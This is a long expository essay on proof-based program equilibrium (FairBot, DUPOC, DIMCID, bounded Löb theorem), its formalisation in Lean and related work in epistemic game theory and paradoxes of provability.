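                         then opponent(DIMCID(k)) = D
    if the search finds one:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The example is the question of what DIMCID(k) does against CooperateBot, and a footnote gives the answer, mutual cooperation, without a proof. The answer seems plausible because CooperateBot never defects, so the statement "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, CooperateBot defects" looks false, and a sound system doesn't prove false statements. The proof search should therefore fail, and DIMCID(k) should cooperate.

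But in arithmetic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID(k) defects, the statement is true whatever CooperateBot does, and there may be a proof of it. So both actions are consistent with the code, as they are when DUPOC plays a copy of itself, and Löb's theorem again determines which one DIMCID(k) takes. Let p be the statement that DIMCID(k) defects against CooperateBot.

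1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because p contradicts the first half. For large k, the longer proof still fits within k characters.
3. The search therefore succeeds and DIMCID(k) defects, so p is true.
4. S can prove that steps 1 to 3 hold for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem, S then proves p for every k above some threshold.

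The correct outcome for large k is therefore (D, C), so DIMCID exploits CooperateBot. When k is tiny, DIMCID(k) cooperates, but only because no proof fits within the limit.

The proof by Duclaux and colleagues takes the same approach. They write q for "the opponent defects", restate the implication as "p or q", and observe that a proof of p yields a proof of "p or q". They put the same limit k on the length of both proofs, which is slightly imprecise because the second proof is longer. Step 1 above allows for the extra lines, as Critch and colleagues do when they analyse CIMCIC.

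These steps don't depend on CooperateBot, so DIMCID(k) defects against any program once k is large enough. In practice, it is a complicated version of DefectBot. Its code was meant to test what the opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated, but the implication it tries to prove is also true if DIMCID defects. CIMCIC uses the same kind of implication without this problem. If CIMCIC had a short proof that it defects, it could prove its implication and would cooperate, making the conclusion of the first proof false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof.

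Critch and colleagues needed the bounded Löb theorem for this example, but they mistakenly judged CooperateBot too simple an opponent to require it. Straight after the example, they use the theorem to prove that DIMCID defects against its own copy and against CUPOD. The mistake also kept them from solving another of their open problems, what DUPOC(k) does against DIMCID(k). Since DIMCID defects for large k, there is no proof that it cooperates, so DUPOC defects as well.

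The correction shows that experts can be wrong about which cases are obvious, and in this case nobody had written down an argument for readers to check. It doesn't show that experts need formal proofs to reason about these programs, because the argument that refutes the footnote is informal and only a few lines long.

Levine reports that in 2026 an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, found a gap in Critch's proof of the bounded Löb theorem, which had been in print since 2019. The model proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. The cooperation of two DUPOCs that search for proofs in S doesn't depend on that repair, because Duclaux and colleagues proved their own version of the theorem and checked it in Lean.

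### Checking the outcomes in Lean

Lean accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a small program, can verify every step of the proof. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, which is useful here because AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 of those lines go towards the degree-16 bound, which Critch and colleagues had covered with a one-sentence assumption. The researchers used an existing Lean library, Foundation, for the underlying logic. Foundation includes Löb's theorem and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to Lean's package index, Reservoir, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem for S was new work.

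Readers still have to judge informally whether the definitions are right. Duclaux and colleagues count ten on which everything depends, including the definitions of a proof's length and of what it means for a program to play an action. Reading these is much easier than reading 159,000 lines, but Lean can't check whether they match what the researchers had in mind. A faulty definition spoiled the formal proof of quadratic reciprocity that DeDeo and Duede describe.

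Duclaux and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first machine-checked treatment of open-source game theory with limits on proof length. They name A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026) as the closest earlier work. ModalAgents formalises the programs of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but those programs have unlimited proof search, so it doesn't deal with proof lengths.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning by five of the same six researchers, makes the other claim, that its library is the first Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based open-source game theory. That description would also cover ModalAgents, so the claim holds only if Berns's library came later or if the claim is limited to bounded searches, the subject of the workshop paper. Levine says the bounded Löb theorem in the workshop library applies to a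 proof calculus made for the purpose, whereas S is a version of ordinary arithmetic.

The workshop library contains nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy. The researchers first proved all 45 outcomes by hand. They then built an automated pipeline that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and produces Lean-verified theorems about its outcomes. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 without help. Such a pipeline could let people use the theory without writing formal proofs. Someone still has to check that the resulting program matches the description, because Lean verifies only what the program does.

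### Outcomes that still depend on proof length

The later library has twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of these pairs for large k. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs have to be.

The difficulty arises when a program cooperates only because its search has failed. For instance, CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k) the search fails, so CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would need a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing. S can prove this by checking every candidate, but that proof would be far too long, and it isn't clear whether a shorter one exists.

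In some cases, no proof within the length limit shows what a program does. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, AntiBot, that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof system S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

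The outcome of DUPOC against CupodTrollBot is (C, C) if DUPOC's search succeeds and (D, C) if it doesn't. Whether it succeeds depends on how many symbols S needs to prove a limited form of its own consistency, namely that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for any particular n, since only finitely many proofs need checking. Work by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák shows that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If DUPOC's search succeeded for large k, about n symbols would be enough.

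Another of the nine pairs is CUPOD against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had also listed as an open problem. They had ruled out (D, C), but the other three outcomes remain possible. Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot, which isn't one of the twelve programs, has a version with a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but they can't determine whether two copies of it cooperate, as two unlimited PrudentBots do. The unlimited program can prove that a search fails by moving to a stronger system, while the bounded one is limited to proofs of at most k symbols.

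When Duclaux and colleagues need a definite answer for these pairs, they assume that the missing proofs don't fit within the limit. They tested how much this assumption matters in a population of eight programs that meet at random, where programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Each program gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Two of the nine pairs occur in this population, and both involve DUPOC. Under the usual assumption, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 959 ended in full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

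## Players as logicians in classical game theory

The idea that players should be able to prove how a game will go is older than program games. In his 1950 dissertation, John Nash looked for a rational prediction of how people will play. He required the prediction to be unique and wrote that "the players should be able to deduce and make use of it". *On definitive solutions of strategic games* (Artemov, 2013) starts from this remark. Nash added that the players have to know the full structure of the game, but he named no axioms or rules of inference for them to use. Since FairBot's programmer has to choose a proof system before the game begins, we can also ask which system Nash's players use.

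Game theorists have since given at least three answers. Robert Aumann described what players know without giving them any proofs. Mamoru Kaneko and Takashi Nagashima gave each player a proof system with a fixed language. Sergei Artemov derived the outcome from the written rules of the game, mostly in ordinary prose.

### Knowledge without proofs

Aumann's 1976 model begins with a set of states. Each state settles everything relevant to the game, including what each player does and knows (Capretta 2007, *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*). For each player, the model groups together the states that the player can't tell apart. A player knows a statement if it is true in every state of the player's group that contains the actual state.

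Suppose Bob rolls a die and tells Alice only whether the result is even. There are six states, and Alice's groups are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. If Bob rolls a 4, Alice knows the result is even, because it is even in all three states of her group. For the same reason, she knows the result isn't 5, and that if it is more than 4, it is 6.

If one statement implies another, the second is true in every state where the first is true. So if the first is true throughout Alice's group of states, the second is too, and Alice knows it without deriving it. She therefore knows every logical consequence of what she knows, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience.

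Logical omniscience covers mathematics as well, since a theorem is true in every state. Suppose Alice knows that two computers are running DUPOC(k) against each other, with a large k. The computers run that code in every state she considers possible, and the code has only one outcome, so she knows that both copies cooperate. Most of the people whom Critch and colleagues polled predicted the opposite, a mistake that nobody who knew the code could make in Aumann's model.

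For Aumann, it therefore doesn't matter which system Nash's players reason in. His own players know everything that follows from their information, whether the proofs are formal or informal, and even if they are too long for anyone to read. This is convenient for studying how knowledge affects a game, but the model can't represent a player who has the right information and hasn't yet worked out what follows from it.

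### Backward induction

Aumann used the model to study common knowledge. A statement is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know privately that their instructor will be late. When one of them says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

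The standard test case is the Centipede game, in which the players take turns and each can stop the game or pass. Fitting, in *Reasoning About Games*, uses a version with three moves:

| How the game ends | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Alice stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Alice passes at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction starts from the last move:

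1. At move 3, Alice gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing. She is rational, so she stops.
2. At move 2, Bob knows that Alice would stop at move 3. He gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so he stops.
3. At move 1, Alice knows that Bob would stop at move 2. She gets 2 by stopping and 1 by passing, so she stops.

Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1, though both would have got more if the game had reached move 3. David Hume gave an argument of this kind in 1740, about two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. They could save both harvests by helping each other, but whoever gets help first has nothing to gain by returning it, so the other farmer doesn't help.

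Aumann proved in 1995 that the argument works in general. In a finite game where the players move in turn and see every earlier move, common knowledge of rationality implies that they follow backward induction at every position, including those they expect never to reach. Alice stops before Bob can make his decision at move 2, but she still has to reason about what he would do if she passed.

Each step back also requires another level of knowledge. Bob has to know that Alice is rational, while Alice, at move 1, has to know that Bob is rational and that he knows she is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first player in a four-move version needs third-order knowledge about rationality and fourth-order knowledge about the rules.

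Fitting shows that mutual knowledge isn't enough even with three moves. He constructs a model in which both players are rational and each knows that both are, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows that she is rational. In that model she passes at move 1.

Fitting also proves formally that common knowledge is enough for backward induction in Centipede games of any length. His proof doesn't assume that what the players know is true, so it also applies to players with mistaken beliefs. It doesn't assume that they know what they know, either. But it still assumes that they believe every theorem of the logic and everything that follows from their beliefs.

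### Checking Aumann's theorem by machine

Two groups have checked Aumann's theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The first was Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono (2006), in *The Inductive and Modal Proof Theory of Aumann's Theorem on Rationality*. They wrote down rules for reasoning about knowledge, represented games as trees, and proved their results by working up from the ends of the branches.

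They traced the theorem to one step that is easy to miss in an informal proof. Aumann counts Alice as rational if she doesn't know of any strategy that would give her more. This means only that, as far as she knows, her choice may be the best, but backward induction requires that it is the best. The inference from "may be" to "is" isn't valid in general.

Vestergaard and colleagues proposed an axiom that allows this inference for decidable statements, which are those the logic can either prove or refute. Comparisons between two payoffs are decidable. With this axiom, they proved that rational players follow backward induction without common knowledge. They also found that a weaker definition of rationality is enough. Aumann compares a player's strategy with every alternative, but the proof only needs to compare the two available moves at each position.

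Capretta replied that the claim is "patently false in the intended interpretation" and suspected that the axioms were too strong. The Centipede game shows why he was right. The new axiom implies, in effect, that if Alice's choice is worse than the alternative, she knows it. But whether passing at move 1 is worse than stopping depends on what Bob will do at move 2. So the axiom gives Alice knowledge of Bob's plans, which she was supposed to derive from common knowledge of rationality.

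In his own version, Capretta defined states, knowledge and games directly in Coq's logic instead of adding special rules for knowledge. He proved the theorem in its original form, with common knowledge as a condition. His definitions make explicit that the theorem requires players to be rational at every position, including those that play never reaches.

Coq accepted both developments, but the first used an axiom that didn't match the informal idea of knowledge. This is an example of the correspondence problem that DeDeo and Duede describe, because the formal theorem was correct but wasn't about the players Aumann had in mind.

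Fitting considers it a truism that a correct mathematical proof is one that can be formalised, and concludes that the formal machinery must exist. But he thinks formalising every argument would "kill the subject". An ordinary argument is generally convincing when it shows that a conclusion follows, but showing that a conclusion doesn't follow may take more care, because an informal counterexample can hide a crucial detail. He therefore spells out his three-move model state by state and checks it against each of his axioms.

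This is sensible advice for theorists, and the first Coq development supports his caution about hidden details. But the advice concerns the proofs researchers publish and leaves open what kind of proofs the players need.

### Players with a proof system of their own

Kaneko and Nagashima (1995), in *Game Logic and its Applications I*, answer that question by giving the players a logic. They begin with a base logic that describes an outside investigator's reasoning. It has seven kinds of axiom and five rules of inference. Besides the usual "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", it has a symbol K for each player, so that K_Alice(A) means Alice knows A.

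The base logic also allows infinitely long conjunctions, which make it possible to write common knowledge as a single formula:

A, and K_Alice(A), and K_Bob(A), and K_Alice(K_Bob(A)), and K_Bob(K_Alice(A)), and so on.

Proving an infinite conjunction requires proving each of its parts, so a proof is a tree that may have infinitely many branches, though each branch is finite. The rules are exact, but a machine couldn't check every such proof line by line, whereas it can check any proof in Peano Arithmetic that way. In this respect the base logic differs from the kind of formal system FairBot uses.

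Kaneko and Nagashima then add axioms that give each player the investigator's abilities. Alice knows the logical axioms and can apply the rules. For example, if she knows A and knows that A implies B, she knows B. This is the second derivability condition with knowledge in place of provability. She also knows what she knows, as in the third condition. In the strongest logic of the series, all these abilities are common knowledge. The players are again logically omniscient, but only about statements they can express in the language of the logic.

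This restriction matters when the players have to choose. Kaneko and Nagashima describe a player's final decision with four axioms. A final decision is a strategy; it is a best reply to the other players' final decisions; if one player reaches a final decision, so do the others; and everyone knows what each final decision is. To satisfy the fourth axiom, the players must know what "final decision" means, so they must know the axioms, know that the others know them, and so on, which makes the axioms common knowledge. Kaneko and Nagashima show that in a game with a single Nash equilibrium, the players can reach a final decision only if there are particular strategies that they commonly know to be that equilibrium.

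They then give a game in which the players can't prove that such strategies exist. Alice chooses top or bottom, Bob left or right, and Carol X or Y. The payoffs are listed in the order Alice, Bob, Carol.

| Alice | Bob | Carol plays X | Carol plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | left | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 9 |
| top | right | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| bottom | left | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| bottom | right | 2, 0, 8 | 1, 0, 0 |

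In each of the eight outcomes, at least one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is one in which the players randomise. Let p be the probability that Alice plays top, q the probability that Bob plays left, and r the probability that Carol plays X. Each player is willing to randomise only if both choices give the same expected payoff:

1. For Bob, 1 − p = p(1 − r).
2. For Alice, 3q(1 − r) = 1.
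3. For Carol, 9p + 9q = 8 + 2pq.

The first two equations give p and q in terms of r. Substituting them into the third gives 24r² − 36r + 5 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (9 − √51)/12, or about 0.155. Then p is about 0.542 and q is about 0.394.

The players' language has the symbols 0, 1, +, −, · and /. With these they can name only rational numbers, so they can't name r, which is irrational because √51 is. But they know the usual axioms for real numbers, which guarantee that square roots exist. From these axioms they can prove that the game has an equilibrium, and this is common knowledge among them.

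But knowing that an equilibrium exists is different from knowing which probabilities form one. Kaneko and Nagashima write the first as C(∃x Nash(x)) and the second as ∃x C(Nash(x)), where C stands for common knowledge. They show that the players' axioms imply the second statement only if they imply, for some nameable x, that x is an equilibrium. No nameable x is an equilibrium, so the second statement isn't provable. Its negation isn't provable either, because it would imply that no equilibrium exists. This is their Theorem 6.A, and Theorem 6.B extends it to whether the players can reach a final decision.

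Kaneko and Nagashima acknowledge that the result depends on the language, since players with a symbol for square roots could name the equilibrium. But they argue that the players can't notice that they need the symbol, because they can prove neither statement. Kaneko and Nagashima imagine a player who tests one fraction after another without end. A square-root symbol also wouldn't help with every game, because any solution between 0 and 1 of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients occurs in the equilibrium of some three-player game. Two-player games whose payoffs are fractions avoid the problem, since they always have an equilibrium in fractions.

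People who argue informally aren't in this position. Someone who had never seen a root sign could solve the three equations above and call r "the smaller solution of 24r² − 36r + 5 = 0", and anyone who followed the algebra would know which number that was. Carol could use a fair coin to play X with probability exactly r. She writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, compares each toss with the corresponding binary digit of r (0.00100111…), and stops at the first toss that differs. She plays X if that toss is a 0 and Y otherwise. This takes two tosses on average.

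The obstacle therefore comes from fixing the vocabulary in advance, and the looser standard removes it. People do sometimes know that a solution exists without being able to find it, but this is usually because the calculation is too long, and an extra symbol wouldn't help with that.

### Conclusions from the rules of the game

Artemov instead objects to Aumann's model because the same rules can have many models, so a statement true in one may not follow from the rules. The players would also need common knowledge of the model itself. An organiser can read out the rules of a game to everyone in plain English, but could hardly announce a diagram of states and groups. Artemov quotes Aumann on this point: "Your mother won't understand if you try to say it semantically."

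Artemov instead starts with a list of statements, which he calls GAME, that gives the available strategies, each player's preferences, and what the players know about the game and each other. A combination of strategies is a solution if GAME implies that the players choose it. It is a definitive solution if GAME also implies that every player knows that the players choose it. This knowledge condition is Artemov's version of Nash's requirement.

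He illustrates the difference with a big country and a small one, each of which can wage war or keep the peace. The big country's payoff is listed first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Small country wages war | Small country keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Big country wages war | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Big country keeps the peace | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

The small country does better by keeping the peace, whatever the big country does. If rationality is common knowledge, the big country can work this out and keeps the peace too. Both then know the outcome, so it is a definitive solution.

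Now suppose that neither country knows that the other is rational, and that a country in doubt picks the strategy with the better worst case. The small country still keeps the peace. The big country gets at least 1 from war but might get 0 from peace, so it attacks. The rules still determine what happens, but the solution isn't definitive, because the big country doesn't know what the small one will do.

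Artemov proves that a definitive solution between rational players is always a Nash equilibrium. If everyone knows what the others will do, a player who could gain by switching would know it, so it would be irrational for her not to switch. But a Nash equilibrium isn't always a definitive solution. If a game has two equilibria, the rules are consistent with the players choosing either one, so the rules can't imply that they choose a particular one.

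A game with a single equilibrium may still have no definitive solution. When the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, the test is to delete any strategy that does worse than another of the same player's strategies whatever the others do, and to repeat this until nothing more can be deleted. The game has a definitive solution if and only if only one combination of strategies is left.

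Artemov calculates that 75% of games with two players, two strategies each and no ties have a definitive solution. In half of all such two-by-two games, a given player has a strategy that is better whatever the other does. Deletion fails only in the quarter of games where neither player has such a strategy. As the number of players or strategies grows, the share of games with a definitive solution falls towards zero.

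These results cover only games in which the players don't randomise. The game of Alice, Bob and Carol has no equilibrium without randomising, so it has no definitive solution. A theorist can make any equilibrium definitive by stipulating that only players who choose it are rational, but Artemov doesn't offer this as a practical definition of rationality. His results support the economist David Pearce's 1984 claim that the rules and payoffs of a game seldom single out one strategy for each player.

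Artemov bases his players' reasoning on a logic of knowledge, but he writes his arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. He assumes that someone could formalise them but sees little reason to do it, and points out that people don't normally prove Pythagoras's theorem formally either. The players can use the same standard of informal proof. The argument about the two countries is complete as it stands, and a minister who had never heard of modal logic could follow it.

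Artemov's framework still assumes that players know whatever follows from the rules. This is a modest demand in the game of the two countries, where the argument has two steps, but a larger one in a game that needs fifty deletions. He lists this logical omniscience among the remaining problems and suggests addressing it by accounting for the complexity of proofs.

### Players who act on what Peano Arithmetic proves

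In Artemov's setting, one can always determine whether a game has a definitive solution, because the deletions end. In *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, a University of Bonn discussion paper, Ewerhart (1997) argues that standard game theory is nevertheless incomplete, meaning that some true statements about rational play are unprovable. His players use Peano Arithmetic, as FairBot does.

In Ewerhart's model, a player excludes an opponent's strategy if Peano Arithmetic proves, from the player's assumptions, that the opponent won't choose it. A rational player chooses a best reply to the strategies that remain. Each player assumes that the other is rational in this sense and makes the same assumption in return. This definition is circular, so Ewerhart uses the diagonal lemma to make it precise. The same lemma produces the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem.

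His main example is another short Centipede game:

| How the game ends | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at move 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice takes the larger payoff at move 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Alice takes the smaller payoff at move 3 | 1 | 2 |

By backward induction, Alice would take the 3 at move 3, so Bob would stop at move 2, so Alice stops at move 1. Ewerhart's players can't complete this argument:

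1. Alice prefers 3 to 1. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that she won't plan to pass and then take the smaller payoff, and Bob excludes this plan.
2. Alice might still plan to pass and then take the 3. If Bob can't exclude this plan, he should stop, because he gets 1 by stopping and 0 by passing.
3. If he could exclude this plan too, he would have no view about what Alice does after passing, and either action would be rational for him.
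4. So Bob is certain to stop only if Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove that Alice rejects the second plan.
5. It doesn't prove this, so Bob stops. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it doesn't, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

The statement that Bob won't pass is therefore true but not provable in Peano Arithmetic. Ewerhart shows that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. Alice can't exclude the possibility that Bob passes, which would give her 3, so she can rationally either stop or pass at move 1. If she passes, Bob stops and she gets 0 instead of the 2 she could have had.

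Several earlier results showed that no definition of rationality meets certain natural requirements, and Ewerhart traces these results to undecidable statements of this kind. But his proofs are about players who act on what Peano Arithmetic proves, and most game theorists don't model players that way. Aumann's players don't have this problem, because they know everything that is true in all the states they consider possible. The problem arises when one player's action depends on the absence of a proof and the other player has to establish that absence in the same system. DUPOC has a similar difficulty with opponents that cooperate only because their search for a proof has failed.

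The theorist doesn't share the players' ignorance. Ewerhart gives a finite procedure that determines, for any finite game of this type, which strategies are possible and which facts about their possibility Peano Arithmetic proves. For the players, he proposes giving each a private model of the others, including what they assume. This makes the problem less severe because Alice's assumptions about Bob no longer have to match those Bob expects her to have.

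Alice's problem is easier if she reasons informally. She can then accept, as mathematicians generally do, Gentzen's result that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and conclude that Bob will stop. So she stops first and gets 2. This takes no special talent, but she must be allowed to use a fact that isn't a theorem of Bob's system.

This works if Bob is the only one restricted to Peano Arithmetic. If both players add the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent to their axioms, Ewerhart's argument applies again to the stronger system, with that system's consistency as the unprovable statement. Two people who haven't committed to a particular formal system could accept that statement too, and the next one, but they would then be relying on a general trust in their own reasoning that no single system in the series can express.

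Two people playing this game for money would probably never run into this difficulty. Ewerhart's Bob acts on whether a proof exists among infinitely many texts, whereas a human Bob acts on whether he has found a reason to think that Alice won't take the 3, and he knows whether he has. Alice will stop at move 1 if she thinks he is unlikely to find one.

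## Reasoners who trust their own informal proofs

Someone who trusts her own reasoning accepts the reflection principle, □p → p, for every statement p. For an informal reasoner, □p means that p has a proof in the ordinary sense, not tied to any particular formal system. In a 2021 essay in the journal Inference, the logician Graham Priest observes that "prove" means something like "establish", which seems to make the principle true by definition. A theorist who wants Alice and Bob to argue as people do would therefore want them to accept it. But the principle contradicts other assumptions that look just as harmless, and the ways of removing the contradiction differ in what they let Alice and Bob prove about each other.

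### A contradiction from trusting proofs

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is not provable". Gödel constructed such a sentence for his first incompleteness theorem, and the diagonal lemma supplies one in any system that includes arithmetic.

1. G ↔ ¬□G (the choice of G)
2. □G → G (the reflection principle)
3. □G → ¬□G (from lines 2 and 1)
4. ¬□G (from line 3, because a statement that implies its own negation is false)
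5. G (from lines 4 and 1)
6. □G (because lines 1 to 5 are a proof of G)

Line 6 contradicts line 4. Peano Arithmetic avoids the contradiction because it doesn't prove line 2.

John Myhill discussed the conflict for the ordinary notion of proof in 1960. According to *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, Richard Montague's general result of 1963 showed that treating necessity as a property of sentences leads to inconsistency in a language that can refer to its own sentences. In *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, Horsten (2005) cites Myhill and Gödel as early writers on the informal notion and is pessimistic about the progress since then.

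Halbach (2026) points out in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that the argument uses only one of the three derivability conditions, the rule that whatever one has proved is provable. Alexander Pruss (2025) sets out a related argument using only facts about proof that intuitionists accept, so rejecting, as they do, the general principle that every statement is either true or false doesn't avoid the problem.

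Line 6, the easiest to overlook, holds only if an argument that appeals to the reflection principle is itself a proof, since the proof of G relies on that principle. Pruss defends a similar assumption because the principle is an axiom and axioms count as provable, but he considers this assumption the philosophically heaviest of those he makes. Alice could instead believe that her proofs are true without allowing that belief as a premise in a proof. She would then believe G without having proved it, and there would be no contradiction.

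### What Löb's theorem says about the same premise

Löb's theorem also starts from □p → p, but it uses all three derivability conditions and applies to each p separately. A reasoner who satisfies the theorem's conditions can prove □p → p only if she can prove p. If she can prove □p → p for every p, she can therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

By Löb's theorem, a reasoner who can prove the reflection principle for just the statement 0 = 1 can prove 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is an ordinary statement, the reasoner cannot avoid inconsistency by keeping the principle for ordinary statements and dropping it only for peculiar sentences like G, a compromise that the argument about G leaves open.

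It also explains why two FairBots need limited trust to cooperate. Their code makes the principle provable only for mutual cooperation. If they could prove every instance of it, they could also prove mutual defection, by Löb's theorem.

Priest compares Löb's proof with a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p". If we replace "provable" with "true", almost the same steps prove any p, including false sentences. The usual explanation is that the principle "'p' is true exactly when p" doesn't hold for every sentence. Priest objects that this explanation doesn't carry over to provability. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, every instance of □p → p is true, though most are unprovable. He thinks we should expect a good axiom system to prove them.

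### The surprise examination

A teacher tells her class that there will be an exam one day next week and that they won't know the evening before that it is coming. A student argues that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening no other day would be left and the class would know. He then rules out Thursday by the same argument, and so on back to Monday, and concludes that there will be no exam. The teacher gives it on Wednesday, and it surprises everyone.

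David Kaplan and Montague analysed a version of this story in 1960, with a judge and a prisoner instead of a teacher and a class. In their version the announcement refers to itself. Adapted to the exam, it is roughly: "Unless you know tonight that this announcement is false, there will be an exam on one of the listed days, and the evening before, you won't know from this announcement that the exam is the next day." Kaplan and Montague then shortened the list. If it contains no days, the part about the exam can't come true, which leaves "You know tonight that this announcement is false." Philosophers call this the paradox of the Knower.

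1. Suppose the announcement is true. Then the student knows that it is false. Whatever he knows is true, so it is false.
2. The announcement is therefore false, since supposing it true leads to a contradiction.
3. The student can follow this argument himself, because he knows that whatever he knows is true. So he knows that the announcement is false.
4. That is exactly what the announcement says, so it is true.

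This is the argument about G with knowledge in place of proof. If G is the statement that the announcement is false, G is true exactly when the student doesn't know G.

The student doesn't need to know any mathematical logic for this, because the words "this announcement" replace Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers. He only needs to meet three assumptions that theorists usually make about players: what he knows is true, he knows that what he knows is true, and he knows what follows from what he knows. Aumann's players meet all three, and his model is still consistent. It represents a statement as the set of states in which it is true, and nothing in the model guarantees that such a set exists for the Knower's sentence.

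### Provability as an operator

Logicians have used the same idea to protect informal provability. The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a variable for a number, such as "the sentence with code x is provable". Stewart Shapiro's 1985 epistemic arithmetic has no such formula for informal provability. It uses the box, an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code number. The lemma therefore can't produce G, and Shapiro can keep the reflection principle for every sentence, along with all three derivability conditions.

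Logicians call this combination of rules S4. Gödel proposed it for provability in 1933 and noted that the box can't mean provability in one fixed formal system, because that system would then prove its own consistency.

Hannes Leitgeb's 2009 account of informal provability belongs to the same tradition. He starts from Gödel's description of a proof as a series of thoughts that convinces a sound mind, and he separates this notion from derivability in a system before studying it with formal tools such as S4. This notion comes closest to how mathematicians talk about proof, but it has no exact boundary. Unlike "provable in Peano Arithmetic", "informally provable" doesn't abbreviate a statement about numbers, so calculation can't always settle whether an argument qualifies.

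Löb's argument for cooperation fails under the S4 rules. Suppose that Alice and Bob each cooperate exactly when the other's cooperation is informally provable, and that both know this. The S4 rules all still hold if "provable" is read as "true", and the two policies then reduce to "Alice cooperates exactly when Bob does". This is satisfied if both cooperate and also if both defect, so the S4 rules can't prove either outcome.

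Epistemic arithmetic still contains Peano Arithmetic and its box for formal provability, for which Löb's theorem holds. If Alice and Bob each agree to cooperate when they find a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other will cooperate, both will cooperate, as FairBots do. But their informal proofs then play no part in the result.

Players also lose the ability to make some general claims. Alice can trust Bob about any particular sentence, but she can't say "Everything Bob has proved is true", because that is a statement about all sentences and requires the gap that Shapiro removed.

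Removing the gap also doesn't remove every source of self-reference, as a game makes clear. Suppose Alice announces that she will cooperate if it is provable that she will defect, and will otherwise defect. This is AntiBot's policy, with informal proofs in place of short formal ones. Bob reasons as follows:

1. If I could prove that Alice will defect, she would defect, because what I prove is true. But by her own rule she would cooperate.
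2. So nobody can prove that she will defect.
3. So by her rule she will defect, and I have just proved it.

Here Alice's policy provides the self-reference that usually comes from the diagonal lemma. In S4, assuming that she provably follows this policy leads to a contradiction. A real Alice could still make the announcement, and she would do one thing or the other. So a theory of this kind must either exclude her policy or prevent Bob from using it as a premise in a proof, and neither restriction follows from anything about Alice herself.

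Patrick Grim similarly argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that treating knowledge as an operator is not enough to escape the paradox. For example, if the language has a truth predicate, "it is provable that the sentence with code x is true" again has a variable for a number. The diagonal lemma then produces a sentence, and if truth behaves as expected for that sentence, the contradiction returns.

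### Levels of provability

Alice could also keep self-reference but divide provability into levels. Let S be a system she accepts, such as Peano Arithmetic. S₁ is S plus the statement "if S proves p, then p" for every p. S₂ extends S₁ in the same way, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939.

S₁ proves the sentence G that was constructed for S, because it can carry out lines 1 to 5. Line 6 would now be "S₁ proves G", which doesn't contradict line 4, "S doesn't prove G". If S is sound, both are true. Alice no longer has a single notion of proof. At each level she can trust the levels below, but she can't prove that her present level is trustworthy.

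Löb's argument still works after this change. Each level is an ordinary formal system that meets the derivability conditions, so two FairBots cooperate whether they search the same level or different ones. But each player has to name a level. Alice can't avoid this by accepting a proof from any finite level, because all the finite levels together make up another formal system, which can't prove its own reflection principle.

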